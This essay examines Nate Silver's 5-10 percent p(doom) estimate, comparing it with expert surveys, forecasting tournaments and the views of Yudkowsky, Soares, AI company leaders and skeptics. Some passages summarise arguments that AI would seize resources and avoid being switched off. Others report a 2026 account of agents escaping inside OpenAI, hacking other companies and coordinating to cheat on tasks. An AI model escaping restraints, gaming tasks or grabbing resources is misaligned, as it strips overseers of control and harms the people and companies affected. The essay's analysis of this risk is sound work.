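# Nate Silver on AI existential risk and p(doom)

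## The estimate Silver gives and what it covers

Nate Silver (born 1978) is an American statistician and writer, best known for his forecasts of US elections. He founded the website FiveThirtyEight and was its editor-in-chief from 2008 to 2023, according to *Nate Silver*, a profile by his podcast publisher, Pushkin. He now writes the newsletter Silver Bulletin and co-hosts the podcast Risky Business with Maria Konnikova, a psychologist and poker player. Since 2024 he has also written about the chance that advanced AI ends or ruins human civilization. People who argue about that chance often give their estimate as a single number, their p(doom), and lists of these numbers usually put Silver's at 5 to 10 percent.

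P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or the permanent ruin of civilization, though the exact event varies by speaker. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces the term to an inside joke of the late 2000s among rationalists, an online community that tries to reason in explicit probabilities. Existential risk, the older and more formal term, means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential from any cause, including asteroids and pandemics. Much of the worry about AI concerns misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. But an AI system could also do terrible harm by doing what somebody asked, such as designing a virus, and speakers often don't say whether their p(doom) includes that.

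Silver came to the subject through gambling. He played online poker for a living until 2006, when Congress added a ban to an unrelated security bill. In passages of his book quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, Silver says this "piqued my interest in politics" because he wanted the people responsible to lose their jobs too. He then became known for baseball statistics and election forecasts. The book, *On the Edge* (August 2024), is about people who take risks for a living and think in expected value, the average of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Silver calls these people the River, and includes among them people in poker, venture capital and crypto, as well as those who build AI and those who fear it. His interviewees for the AI chapters included Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI. Silver numbered the chapter on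 AI existential risk, "Termination", with an infinity sign.

Silver's election work also suggests how he would want a small probability read. In 2016 he gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning, while prediction markets stood at about 17 percent. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that much of the political and media establishment turned on Silver for what they saw as a bad forecast, while gamblers thanked him because it had made them money. Events with a 29 percent chance happen fairly often. Events with a 5 to 10 percent chance happen, on average, once in every ten to twenty tries, and a poker player sees many of those in an evening.

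### The figures on record

The record of Silver's own p(doom), in his own words, is short. It seems to hold one entry.

The book came first, and it gives many other people's probabilities. The blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes through the 56 pages of "Termination" and lists the averages Silver gives for AI experts and for forecasters with good records, along with the highest expert figure he names, "20 to 30 percent". The blogger mentions no number of Silver's own, and neither do the LessWrong reviewer and the Cato Institute reviewer, who found Silver's conclusions on most issues "sensible, generally middle-of-the-road". This evidence is second-hand, and all three could have missed a passing remark in a long chapter, but a famous forecaster's own p(doom) is about the first thing a reviewer would look for. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Silver does hold that existential risk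 is plainly real and important if AI keeps advancing.

In the book, Silver ranks technologies by how much they change the world, on what he calls the Technological Richter Scale, and a chart shows how good or bad the results might be at each level. For level 10, the top, the chart puts the odds of a very good or a very bad result at 50/50, according to Mowshowitz in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. That is a conditional probability, the chance of a bad outcome *given* that AI reaches level 10. The overall chance is that figure multiplied by the chance of reaching level 10 at all, so it would be 10 percent if the chance of reaching level 10 were 20 percent, and 40 percent if it were 80. Even then, "very bad" may include outcomes short of doom. The chart is therefore compatible with nearly any p(doom) below 50 percent, and does not show that Silver's is 50 percent.

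In "It's time to come to grips with AI", a Silver Bulletin post of 27 January 2025, Silver places himself between doomers, who expect catastrophe, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. He says his own estimate is in line with an expert consensus of 5 to 10 percent.

No newer figure has surfaced. Silver's tone has changed, though. In a note of 24 November 2026 introducing his post "AI is moving way too fast", Silver (2026) called the situation "increasingly unhinged". The note contains no probability, and inferring one from that phrase would be guesswork. He could be more alarmed because he thinks disaster is more likely, because he thinks it is equally likely but closer, or because he thinks the people in charge are handling the risk badly. Silver has also discussed AI at length in interviews and on his own podcast, so a newer spoken estimate may have been missed. The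 public lists that collect such remarks cite his January 2025 post.

### Whose range is it?

Those lists give "5–10%" as Silver's estimate. Taken literally, though, the January 2025 passage attributes that range to the experts, and Silver says only that he agrees with them.

This distinction matters little for most purposes. Either way, Silver's estimate is far above those of people who put the risk at a fraction of a percent, and far below Yudkowsky's, which is above 95 percent. It also makes little difference to the argument that the danger deserves serious attention, which holds at both 4 and 11 percent.

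The range of 5 to 10 percent describes where Silver thinks the experts are, so its width doesn't measure his own uncertainty. A forecaster who gave that range for his own belief would normally mean that his best guess lies inside it. Being in line with the range is a looser claim, and a guess of 4 or 12 percent might qualify. The two ends are also further apart than they look. Five percent is odds of 19 to 1 against and ten percent is 9 to 1 against, so the upper end doubles the loss in an expected-value calculation.

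If Silver reached his p(doom) by looking at what AI researchers think and finding no good reason to depart from it, his estimate adds little independent information. A reader who averaged ten researchers' estimates and then added Silver's as an eleventh would mostly be counting the researchers' views again. Deferring to experts in this way is reasonable and common among forecasters, because an average of informed people tends to beat most individuals. But Silver's figure would then reflect his trust in the experts more than anything he has worked out about AI himself.

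Experts may not have a consensus for Silver's estimate to match. Silver already used the phrase "scientific consensus" for AI risk in the book, and the LessWrong reviewer, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament on the subject, thought it might be too strong. The reviewer noted that experts disagree about how likely AI is to go rogue, what that would look like, and even whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. An average can hide even large disagreements. For example, if nine people estimate the risk at 1 percent and one estimates it at 71 percent, the average is 8 percent, even though none of them believes that figure.

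### What counts as doom

Silver's estimate in the January 2025 post covers both civilization destroying itself and a dystopia caused by misaligned AI. Extinction is therefore only part of his figure, and he does not say how large a part.

According to *Artificial Intelligence*, Silver's "Termination" chapter contains at least three meanings of doom. In the strictest, all humans and all other life on Earth die. The second is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is close to the standard definition of existential risk. Billions of people could survive that, but in a condition from which civilization could never recover. In the third, people are still around but "kept in check", while a coalition of AI systems makes the big decisions. The expert averages Silver reports refer to yet another event, in which all but five thousand humans are gone by 2100.

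Some of these events include others. If everyone dies, humanity's potential is lost too, so nobody can consistently give the first a higher probability than the second. The third is harder to classify. Suppose AI systems run the world and people live long, comfortable lives with no say in anything important. Some would call that doom because the loss of control is permanent, while others would call it a good outcome. Silver's word "dystopia" seems to exclude this comfortable version, but he doesn't specify which cases count, and someone who included it would give a higher probability with the same beliefs about the future.

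"Self-destruction" also broadens the event. On an ordinary reading, it includes people using AI to wreck civilization, through a war or an engineered plague, even if no AI system is misaligned. Some forecasters exclude such cases and use p(doom) only for AI that escapes human control. Their figures will tend to be lower than Silver's even where they agree with him on every detail.

An invented example shows how much this can do. Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is a 3 percent chance that AI kills everyone and a further 5 percent chance that people survive in a lasting dystopia. The two outcomes exclude each other, so the chances add up. Split by date, the beliefs might look like this:

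| Outcome (invented numbers) | By 2050 | After 2050 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| People survive in a lasting dystopia | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Either one | 3% | 5% | 8% |

This forecaster can honestly give a p(doom) of 3 percent, meaning extinction, or 8 percent, meaning either outcome. Only the second answer falls within 5 to 10 percent. A listener who heard these answers from two different people would assume that they disagreed, even though both answers are consistent with the same beliefs.

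The same problem affects Silver's claim to be "in line with" the experts. Their average in his book, 8.8 percent, falls within the 5 to 10 percent range, but it is the probability of humanity's near-extinction by a fixed date. Silver's estimate covers a broader event that includes dystopia. If he put 8 percent on self-destruction and dystopia together, his probability of near-extinction alone would be lower, unless he gave dystopia no weight. That would make him somewhat more optimistic than the experts he says he agrees with. It is unclear from the passage whether he meant this, and he may have been speaking loosely, as nearly everyone does about p(doom).

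### By when

The answers in the table also depend on the time frame. The forecaster who says 8 percent for "ever" would say 3 percent for "by 2050", and 1 percent for extinction by 2050.

Silver attaches no date to his estimate, so it could cover the next twenty years, this century or all of the future. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes a more specific estimate from Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. That looks close to Silver's 5–10 percent, even though Hubinger's estimate covers a narrower event and a shorter period, both of which should lower the number. Suppose, purely for comparison, that Silver meant 8 percent by 2100. Spread evenly over the 75 years from 2025, that is about 0.1 percent a year, compared with at least 1 percent a year for Hubinger.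 Without a date from Silver, we can't tell how large the gap really is, because the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly. If he expects most of it to fall in the next decade or two, the gap is considerably smaller.

The missing date also makes this an unusual number for Silver to give. On Risky Business, he and Konnikova once discussed an asteroid with a 3 percent chance of hitting the Earth as an example of how to think about unlikely but extremely harmful events. That estimate was for one well-defined collision, and the risk later fell to nearly zero. His election forecasts could be checked on election night, but an undated p(doom) has no set date for checking it. A decade without a catastrophe would be modest evidence against Hubinger's figure, since he too thought survival more likely than not. How much it should lower Silver's figure depends on when he thinks the danger falls, which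 he hasn't said.

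## How Silver weighs Yudkowsky, AI company leaders and skeptics

People who argue about doom are often arguing about how large AI's impact will be. The Technological Richter Scale, which Silver introduces late in *On the Edge*, is useful mainly for separating those two disputes.

### How big, before how bad

Silver's scale runs from 1 to 10. In the definition Mowshowitz quotes, it is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale, and each step up means a tenfold increase in power. Bigger events are also rarer, so 6s happen about ten times as often as 7s. A 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and a 4 is an invention that somebody pays for. The argument about AI concerns the top four levels.

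| Level | What it means | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of its decade | Credit cards (a low 7), social media (a high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking over humans' dominant position on Earth |

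On Silver's scale, a high 6 is a candidate for technology of the year, a 7 is a technology of the decade and an 8 is a technology of the century. If that pattern continues, a 9 comes about once in a thousand years and a 10 about once in ten thousand, which fits Silver's benchmark for a 10, the rise of humans to dominance roughly twelve thousand years ago. The pattern alone implies about a 1 percent chance of a 10 in any given century. This long-run average probably understates the present rate, because invention has sped up a lot, but anyone who expects a 10 soon still needs evidence about AI in particular.

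The placements are judgment calls. Silver puts the blockchain among the 7s. Mowshowitz objected and polled his followers on blockchain against several of the 6s, and blockchain lost badly. Nobody knows how to measure a tenfold difference in impact, so the scale is more useful for ranking than for calculation.

According to the LessWrong reviewer, skeptics think AI will reach 8 at most on the scale this century, worriers expect about 10, and almost nobody predicts anything between 8.5 and 9.5. Mowshowitz explains the gap by saying he finds it hard to imagine AI reaching 9 and stopping there, since a system that capable could probably help build one smarter than people.

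Suppose two people both accept the even odds of disaster that Silver's chart shows at level 10, but one gives AI a 2 percent chance of reaching that level and the other gives it 90 percent. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome are then 1 percent and 45 percent, and they could argue about whether AI can be made safe without realizing that they agree on that question. Mowshowitz would like skeptics to admit it if they expect AI to reach about level 8 and would be very worried by anything above 9.

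A technology's magnitude doesn't fully determine how dangerous it is. Nuclear weapons are only a 9, yet Silver calls them the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity. An AI system that stopped improving well short of 10 could still help someone make a weapon that nobody could defend against.

In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, Silver gave odds on the magnitude of AI's impact. He gave a 25 percent chance that AI "blows our socks off" fairly soon and another 25 percent that it does so over the next one to three decades. He gave the remaining 50 percent to AI being more important than the internet or the automobile without fundamentally changing human affairs, which would make it a high 8 or so. He added that he doesn't take superhuman general intelligence for granted.

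These numbers seem slightly inconsistent with his p(doom) of 5 to 10 percent. If blowing our socks off means level 10, the chart's even odds imply a 25 percent chance of a very bad outcome. The figures could be reconciled if some of those worlds stop short of level 10, or if a very bad outcome can fall short of doom. But a 50 percent chance of transformation and a 5 to 10 percent chance of doom imply a 10 to 20 percent chance of doom given transformation. That position is coherent, but much more optimistic than even odds. Silver gave the figures on different occasions and may never have multiplied them together.

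### Who stands where

In "It's time to come to grips with AI", the January 2025 post that Silver Bulletin's year in review counts among the newsletter's better work, Silver sorts opinion with two questions. Is AI among the most important technologies ever? And is it good or bad for humans? The camps fall into the resulting matrix roughly like this:

| | Good for humans | Bad for humans |
|---|---|---|
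| **Among the most important technologies ever** | Accelerationists, and Altman most of the time | Doomers such as Yudkowsky |
| **Not among them** | People who expect useful software and little more | Critics who think AI is overhyped and harmful anyway |

The matrix doesn't represent uncertainty well. Silver belongs in the top row, but he puts most of his weight on the left column and enough on the right to worry him. The same is true of anyone who builds AI while fearing it.

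Most people in the top row belong to the River, so they tend to reason in probabilities, but they disagree about p(doom). Silver contrasts the River with the Village, which he describes as "basically the liberal establishment", meaning academia, media and government, in a line the careers charity 80,000 Hours quoted when it interviewed him in 2024. He complains that the Village has mostly ignored AI risk. If he's right, the institutions that normally restrain risky industries have left AI to people defined by their taste for risk, a group in which Silver includes himself.

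### Yudkowsky and the trouble with one big idea

Yudkowsky's case for near-certain doom starts from the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without humans who can switch the system off. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, so they can't easily check a system's goals before it acts. If the system is much smarter than they are, humanity may not survive the first serious mistake, so developers can't rely on the usual engineering method of learning from failure and trying again.

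According to the LessWrong reviewer, Silver listened to Yudkowsky fairly carefully and decided that he is a bit too much of a hedgehog. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin used that term for thinkers who know one big thing, as opposed to foxes, who know many things. Silver would rather spread his belief over a range of more uncertain models, citing the researcher Ajeya Cotra as an example. Cotra is best known for a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world, which was weighted across six ways of estimating the computing power required.

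As a complaint about certainty this seems right. It doesn't get anyone to 5 or 10 percent, however. Suppose a forecaster considers just two models: Yudkowsky's, in which the chance of doom is 98 percent, and a reassuring one in which it is 2 percent. The overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how much the forecaster trusts each:

| Trust in Yudkowsky's model | Overall chance of doom |
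|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 8% | 10% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% |

Every row in the table is a case of model uncertainty. To arrive at Silver's range, the forecaster must give Yudkowsky's model a weight of about 3 to 8 percent. That weight has to come from the merits of the argument, because the advice to be a fox doesn't supply it. Uncertainty does rule out extreme estimates, both high and low. A skeptic who puts doom at one in a thousand is also thinking like a hedgehog, because that estimate requires being almost sure that Yudkowsky is wrong.

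Yudkowsky's defenders have a stronger reply than this. They argue that most ways of building something smarter than humanity end badly and only a few end well, though they don't claim to know how AI would kill everyone. If they're right, being unsure how things will go is no comfort, just as being unsure which lottery numbers will come up doesn't make your ticket more likely to win. Mowshowitz holds a version of this view. He takes model uncertainty as seriously as Silver does but still thinks the odds are against us. Whenever he imagines surviving a level 10, several things have to go better than he expects, and he attributes much of his remaining hope to "Model Error", the chance that he is thinking about the whole thing wrongly.

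The main disagreement is over whether catastrophe or survival needs special explanation. Doubt about each step lowers p(doom) if catastrophe requires a long series of things to go wrong, but raises it if survival requires a long series of things to go right.

### Soares on Risky Business

In November 2025 Silver and Konnikova hosted Nate Soares, one of the argument's main proponents, on their podcast. Soares had just written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, and he wants AI development to stop completely. Pushkin, the podcast's publisher, granted in its description of the episode, *Society is betting on AI*, that the book's thesis might feel extreme at a time of AI slop and talk of a bubble about to burst.

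One of the more substantial doubts about the thesis is whether an AI system can carry out a plan with many steps without getting one wrong. Silver had described his own version of this worry to ChinaTalk. When he codes late at night, he gives the AI model Claude a discrete task whose result he can check, because he doesn't want a bad procedure "that chains into other bad procedures". Arithmetic partly supports this worry. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a hundred-step plan without error only 37 percent of the time. But at 99.9 percent per step, it will do so 90 percent of the time, so a small gain in reliability per step can make an unreliable system dependable. A system that detects and corrects its own mistakes does better still.

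Later events have weakened that doubt. In their anniversary post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) report that agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, were automating hours-long software tasks by 2025. In May 2026 agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and got onto the internet, and by July they were hacking other companies. They had coordinated in swarms to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access.

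That account fairly illustrates one part of Yudkowsky's argument, that systems with ordinary goals will take resources and escape their restraints if it helps. But nothing in it shows that the agents wanted anyone dead, and people shut them down. It is a long step from there to near-certain extinction. A forecaster who had given Yudkowsky's model 5 percent of the weight could reasonably give it more after the summer of 2026 and still keep it below half.

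Silver has moved toward Soares on at least one point. In his note of 24 November 2026, he wrote that it seemed "insane" for OpenAI, Anthropic and others to race toward superintelligence when they "don't really have a confident plan to control it", a view Soares would share. The note doesn't include a new p(doom).

### The people building it

According to Paolo Confino, who interviewed Silver for *Fortune* in August 2024, Altman told Silver that the upside of AI was too great not to gamble on the risks, and that the naysayers were "people who want to be pessimistic because it makes them cool". Silver found it hard to tell how much risk Altman would really accept, because people in the River like saying outlandish things to get a reaction. He put Altman "very much in that troll camp", and saw Altman's reported search for $7 trillion to build AI chips as another example of trolling.

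Other AI company leaders sound much more pessimistic. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said in a 2023 podcast interview that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization might be 10 to 25 percent. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said 10 to 20 percent in 2024. Silver's range ends at 10 percent, where both of theirs begin, so he is less worried than some of the people building AI.

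Silver told ChinaTalk that he is never quite sure whether to judge an argument purely on its merits or to consider who is making it, and that in poker the same action can mean something completely different coming from a different player. Altman's optimism about AI is to be expected from someone raising money, so it is weak evidence. Amodei's warning looks more like an admission against interest, although "our product could end the world" is also a way of saying that the product is very powerful. People who thought the risk was 90 percent would mostly refuse to build AI, so a survey of builders leaves out the most frightened. Silver also doesn't rate the companies highly as forecasters. His understanding in 2025 was that they put little effort into working out how the world would change if they succeeded.

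His deeper objection is to the way gamblers reason. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, now in prison for fraud, used to say that he would press a button with a 50 percent chance of destroying the world if the other 50 percent made it slightly more than twice as good. By expected value this is correct. If the present world is worth 1, a press gives a half chance of slightly more than 2 and a half chance of 0, which averages slightly more than 1. By the same reasoning, he should then press again. After ten presses the world has about one chance in a thousand of still existing, yet the expected value has risen every time, because a world that survived all ten would be worth more than a thousand of the present one.

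Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host, had assumed this was just a philosophical exercise. Silver, who spoke with Bankman-Fried five or six times, thought Bankman-Fried was relatively serious. Silver said a sensible gambler maximizes the expected return only on the condition that the risk of ruin stays very low. Musk could overpay for Twitter by billions because the purchase couldn't ruin him.

Silver mentioned the Kelly criterion, the standard formula for sizing sports bets, but declined to go into it. It gives the fraction of your money to stake so that your bankroll grows as fast as possible over the long run, and that fraction is never 100 percent on a bet you might lose. If the button's good outcome made the world 2.1 times as good, the fraction would be about 4.5 percent. But nobody can stake only 4.5 percent of humanity's survival, and building superintelligence, if it is as dangerous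 as Amodei says, stakes all of it.

No gambler would call a 5 to 10 percent chance of ruin "very low", so by Silver's own estimate the people building AI are breaking his rule. Altman can answer that people will also die if AI is held back, since it might cure diseases and end poverty. Those losses would be enormous, but civilization would survive them. A better answer would be that AI could protect us from other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics, but that would justify the bet only if AI lowered those risks by about as much as the risk it added.

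*Poker is Fun, AI is Intimidating*, a review in The Daily Economy, argues that gambling is the wrong way to think about AI. It says that poker players make money through constrained moves that keep them at the table, and that none of them bets on literal Russian roulette, whereas AI companies are accused of risking everything. This is a fair criticism of Silver's book, half of which is about casinos, though Silver said more or less the same thing to 80,000 Hours.

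Silver has another reason to distrust the judgment of successful founders, which he calls winners' tilt. Tilt is a poker term for playing emotionally in a way that lowers your expected value. Silver thinks winning a couple of contrarian bets can be just as damaging as the losses people usually associate with tilt, and he names Musk and the investor Peter Thiel as examples. Nearly all the people with the most power over AI have had such a run. In the book, Silver looks at the mess Bankman-Fried made of a crypto exchange and asks readers to imagine someone like him in charge of AI.

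### The skeptics

Silver shares more of the skeptics' doubts than his rhetoric suggests. He told ChinaTalk that language models are good partly because they learn from human data and feedback, and that he was less sure how far they could go beyond these in fields unlike pure mathematics. He doubted that AI would become super-persuasive because people adjust, as they do to a clever fundraising email after seeing it fifty times. He expected politics and international relations to resist AI longer than most fields.

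In 2024, Mowshowitz compiled a long list of arguments against transformative AI and found most of them weak. One he took more seriously was that progress might be near the top of an S-curve, with returns about to diminish. Two years later, that argument looks weak too. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack at the level of a nation-state.

Silver objects to people who refuse to engage with the risk. "To dismiss these concerns is ignorant," he writes in a passage that Confino quotes: ignorant of the scientific consensus and of the terms of the debate, and incurious about humanity's urge to push technology to the edge, "with no clear exceptions so far". The appeal to consensus is the weakest part, given how widely experts disagree. The historical claim is stronger, though human cloning might be an exception. Silver's criticism applies only to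 people who haven't looked into the concerns, not to someone who works through Yudkowsky's argument and arrives at a p(doom) of half a percent.

In his January 2025 post, Silver makes the same criticism of the left for treating AI as overhyped. The left's reply has since shifted. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects to presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption, which leaves out data centers and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Someone can hold that view and still think AI is enormously important, so Silver's complaint about hype doesn't apply to it. But Lennard's argument is about where attention should go. Executives may well profit from talk of doom, which is a reason to discount their testimony, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

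*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) separates AI safety from AI doom. Steven Pinker, a psychologist, has argued since at least his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that doomers confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate, and that evolution gave humans this desire but nobody need give it to a machine. This objection is better than most because it still applies at level 10. Yudkowsky answers that a machine could seek power without such a desire, because power is useful for almost any goal. The runaway software agents that went looking for resources in 2026 are some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though a handful of agents is a small sample for predicting how a superintelligence would behave.

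Some suspect that the whole exercise is bogus. Harford jokes that when there are too many strands to keep in your head, you can always make up a number and call it p(doom). Some of Silver's own remarks support this suspicion. He told ChinaTalk that a bad model is sometimes worse than no model. He also told 80,000 Hours that effective altruists, who try to do good by calculation and include many of the people worried about AI, learn less about the limits of their models than gamblers do because they have less at stake. A poker player who misjudges the odds loses money that night, but nobody who gives a p(doom), including Silver, gets that kind of correction.

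*Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, an essay on the computer scientist Cal Newport's website, may be the skeptics' best reply because it concedes so little. It attributes the harms of AI to reckless experiments by companies chasing a superintelligence that isn't coming, and argues that the same companies could make useful products under ordinary safety rules. Newport and Silver are far apart on the Technological Richter Scale. Yet both object to the race, Silver because the companies might build superintelligence and Newport because of the harm they cause while trying.

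## Silver's figure against expert surveys and superforecasters

Silver says his estimate is in line with the experts'. Whether that's true depends on which experts he means and, to a surprising degree, on whether you use their median or mean estimate.

### The tournament behind the book's averages

The two averages in *On the Edge*, 8.8 percent for AI experts and 0.7 percent for forecasters with good records, almost certainly come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts on AI or other threats to humanity, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the term "superforecaster", was one of the organizers.

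For the extinction question, participants estimated the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or cut the world's population below 5,000 by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100.

Participants worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for well-argued written rationales. The organizers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for accuracy on questions about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for the later dates. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored best. The method assumes that thinking hard about a question brings people closer to the truth and is also the best way to predict the answers of others who think hard about it.

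Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, gives the medians for extinction by 2100 as 3 percent for AI experts and 0.38 percent for superforecasters. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians are 12 percent and 2.13 percent. Neither pair matches Silver's numbers.

Silver's figures are probably means of the answers from the 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters who responded to the extinction question. *Artificial Intelligence* calls them averages, and the spread of answers is consistent with that. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more and a quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. These answers can't average much below 4 percent, and they would average 8.8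 percent if the most worried quarter averaged in the mid-twenties. So a few very worried people can account for most of the gap between 3 and 8.8 percent. At least half of the AI experts in the tournament gave answers below the bottom of Silver's range.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other, though ideal reasoners who share their evidence should move at least somewhat closer together. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result that could embarrass them was due in their lifetimes. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

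The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that after working through the question together, the concerned side still put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. The date matters a lot, because even some of the skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Silver's estimate has no date, so a few of those skeptics might accept it as it stands.

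### Where "5 to 10 percent" probably comes from

A different source fits Silver's range better. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and put one of three similar questions about extinction to most of them:

- How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.
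- How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause the same thing? The median was 10 percent and the mean 19.4 percent.
- How likely are future AI advances to cause it within the next 100 years? The median was 5 percent and the mean 14.4 percent.

The survey's medians range from 5 to 10 percent, the same range Silver gives. The outcome in the survey also resembles his, since it includes permanent disempowerment as well as death, and two of the three versions of the question have no deadline. Silver probably had this survey in mind, though this is a guess.

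Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could ruin us, so its median probability should be no higher than the 5 percent given for the broader question, but it was 10 percent. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the change in wording moved the median by the full width of Silver's range.

Silver's claim therefore holds if you use the survey's median or the tournament's mean. His 5 to 10 percent is well below the survey's mean of 16 percent and above the tournament's median. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean is the better choice if you think any of them might be right and can't tell which. The experts' average triples when you switch from the median to the mean, so "consensus" overstates how much they agree.

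*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Survey results also depend heavily on who answers, and people who attend an event about AI risk tend to be worried already. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent when researchers put a version of the first question to the audience of a public event at Harvard.

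The newest expert figures come from LEAP, a standing panel that answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports them for two scenarios. If AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2 percent chance that it kills more than a tenth of humanity in some five-year period before 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gives a 10 percent chance.

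In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave nearly the same event a 12 percent chance, without assuming rapid progress. The two panels differ, so the comparison is weak evidence that experts have become less worried. But it gives no support to the idea that expert estimates rose sharply over four years of startling progress.

The table puts the figures side by side. All are medians except where it says otherwise.

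| Who | Event | By | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | Self-destruction or a dystopia from misaligned AI | No date | 5–10% (his own) | January 2025 |
| XPT AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% (mean probably 8.8%) | 2022 |
| XPT superforecasters | Same | 2100 | 0.38% (mean probably 0.7%) | 2022 |
| XPT AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% | 2022 |
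| XPT superforecasters | Same | 2100 | 2.13% | 2022 |
| AI researchers, first wording | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (mean 16.2%) | 2023 |
| AI researchers, second wording | Same, through loss of control | No date | 10% (mean 19.4%) | 2023 |
| AI researchers, third wording | Same as first wording | Within 100 years | 5% (mean 14.4%) | 2023 |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% | 2026 |
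| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Same | 2100 | 10% | 2026 |
| LEAP experts | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Same | 2050 | 70% | 2026 |

In the last two rows, the superforecasters are the more worried group. They accept that AI will do serious damage, but they doubt that a disaster would go as far as human extinction.

### Experts or superforecasters?

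Silver's figure is close to the average of the more worried of two groups, whose averages differ by a factor of twelve. This may seem surprising, because he made his name by beating experts with general forecasting methods, and he told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that people who think in expected value should trust markets a little more and lean toward common sense. The closest thing to a market on this question is the forecasting site Metaculus, where jzima's question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) stood at 1 percent in late 2025, for extinction from any cause.

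*Artificial Intelligence* reports both of the book's averages but gives no reason from Silver for preferring either, so any account of his reasons is partly inference. The most likely reason is that he thinks AI could be one of the biggest technologies ever. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which works badly if AI is unlike anything before it.

The record since 2022 supports his case. XPT participants also predicted how well AI models would do on certain benchmarks. You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that models later achieved on four benchmarks, while domain experts had given 24.6 percent. Both groups underestimated the models' progress, superforecasters more so. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters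 Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the level LEAP superforecasters most often picked as likeliest for AI has since risen from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", or from 7 to 8 on Silver's scale.

This doesn't close the gap, though, because the two groups disagree mostly about what powerful AI would do, not how soon it will arrive. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labor arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. Even with the same assumption about timing, the superforecasters' figure was a sixth of the experts'.

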